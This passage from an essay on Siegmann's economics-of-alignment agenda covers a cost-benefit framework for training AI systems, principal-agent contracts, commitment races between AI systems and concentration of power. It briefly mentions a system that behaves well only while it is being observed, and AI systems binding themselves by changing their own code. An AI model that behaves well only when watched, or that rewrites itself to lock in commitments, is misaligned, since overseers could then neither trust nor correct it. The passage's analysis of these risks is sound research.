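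The agenda then offers a framework for deciding whether a training process is worth running. It considers how likely the process is to produce the intended behaviour, how much damage a failure would do, what the training costs, and how good the intended system would be for its user and for society. A footnote gives the terms for a more general version. For each behaviour *g* that training might produce, *p(g)* is its probability, *wₛ(g)* the benefit to whoever runs the system, and *wₒ(g)* the benefit to everyone else. The cost of training is *c*. Put together, they give

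value to the developer = Σ p(g) wₛ(g) − c

value to society = Σ p(g) [wₛ(g) + wₒ(g)] − c

Siegmann's example of a dangerous failure is an AI system that designs vaccines and works 99% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the company and 50 to everyone else, and that training costs 30. If the system produces nothing in the other 1% of cases, the company gains 69 on average and society as a whole gains 118.5. If it instead produces a deadly virus that looks like a vaccine, doing 20,000 in damage to everyone else, society loses 81.5 on average. The company still gains 69 if it doesn't have to pay for the damage, so it goes ahead.

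Making failures harmless can therefore be worth more than making them slightly rarer. Siegmann also notes that, without strong regulation, a training process that is good for everyone can still go unused if it costs too much. The framework can't provide the probabilities, though, and these are hardest to estimate for a system that behaves well only because it is being observed.

Siegmann lists four kinds of system that might be both safe and competitive: forecasters, narrow tools, obedient assistants, and very intelligent systems that people study for their knowledge and then switch off. In the background paper, Siegmann is wary of autonomous agents. Siegmann also disagreed there with the economist Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors, and thought it at least plausible that AI agents would arrive relatively soon. Agents are now in ordinary commercial use, so Siegmann was right.

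### Contracts, conflict and later agendas

Economists new to alignment often see it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, such as an employer, must get another to act in its interest but cannot observe everything the other does. Siegmann thought the analogy showed why alignment is difficult, since nobody can write a contract or a training goal that covers every situation. But it had not yet helped anyone solve the problem. Unlike an employer, who has to take a worker's preferences as given, a developer can change an AI system's preferences through training. Another difference is that a developer can reward the system only before deploying it.

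Later work has treated the analogy as more useful. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists written or revised in 2026, describes alignment in these terms and repeats a question from the UK AI Security Institute about a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know what actions a worker could take, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that no action can severely harm the employer, which is the wrong assumption for a powerful AI system. The institute asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption. This doesn't resolve Siegmann's objection, but the question is precise enough for an economic theorist to start work on now, unlike most of those in the 2023 agenda.

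The two documents are closer on conflict between AI systems. Siegmann points out that AI systems might be able to bind themselves to future actions far more credibly than people can, for instance by changing their own code. This could help them cooperate, because each could commit to cooperating if the other does. It could also start a race to commit first. Suppose two systems are dividing a resource, and the first to commit to accepting no less than 60% will get that share. If both rush to make this commitment, no division can satisfy them both. Siegmann asks which norms or built-in commitments would prevent this. The later guide, again drawing on the institute, raises the question of which equilibrium concept economists should use when AI systems can credibly signal their commitments, since a standard one may be too narrow.

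Siegmann covers the remaining topics more briefly. Causal models get one sentence and two references. Social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, gets a short paragraph on how to align AI with a whole society once developers can align it with a single user.

Siegmann had asked what could keep power sufficiently dispersed. The newer guide, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, goes further by describing how economic change could undermine democracy. It argues that governments that depend on people's work have had to give them a political voice in return, and that if AI replaces that work, a small elite could live off AI as some elites now live off oil. The overlap between the two documents is not evidence that the later writers used Siegmann's agenda. Both draw on the same literature, including Jones's work on when to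 stop developing AI.
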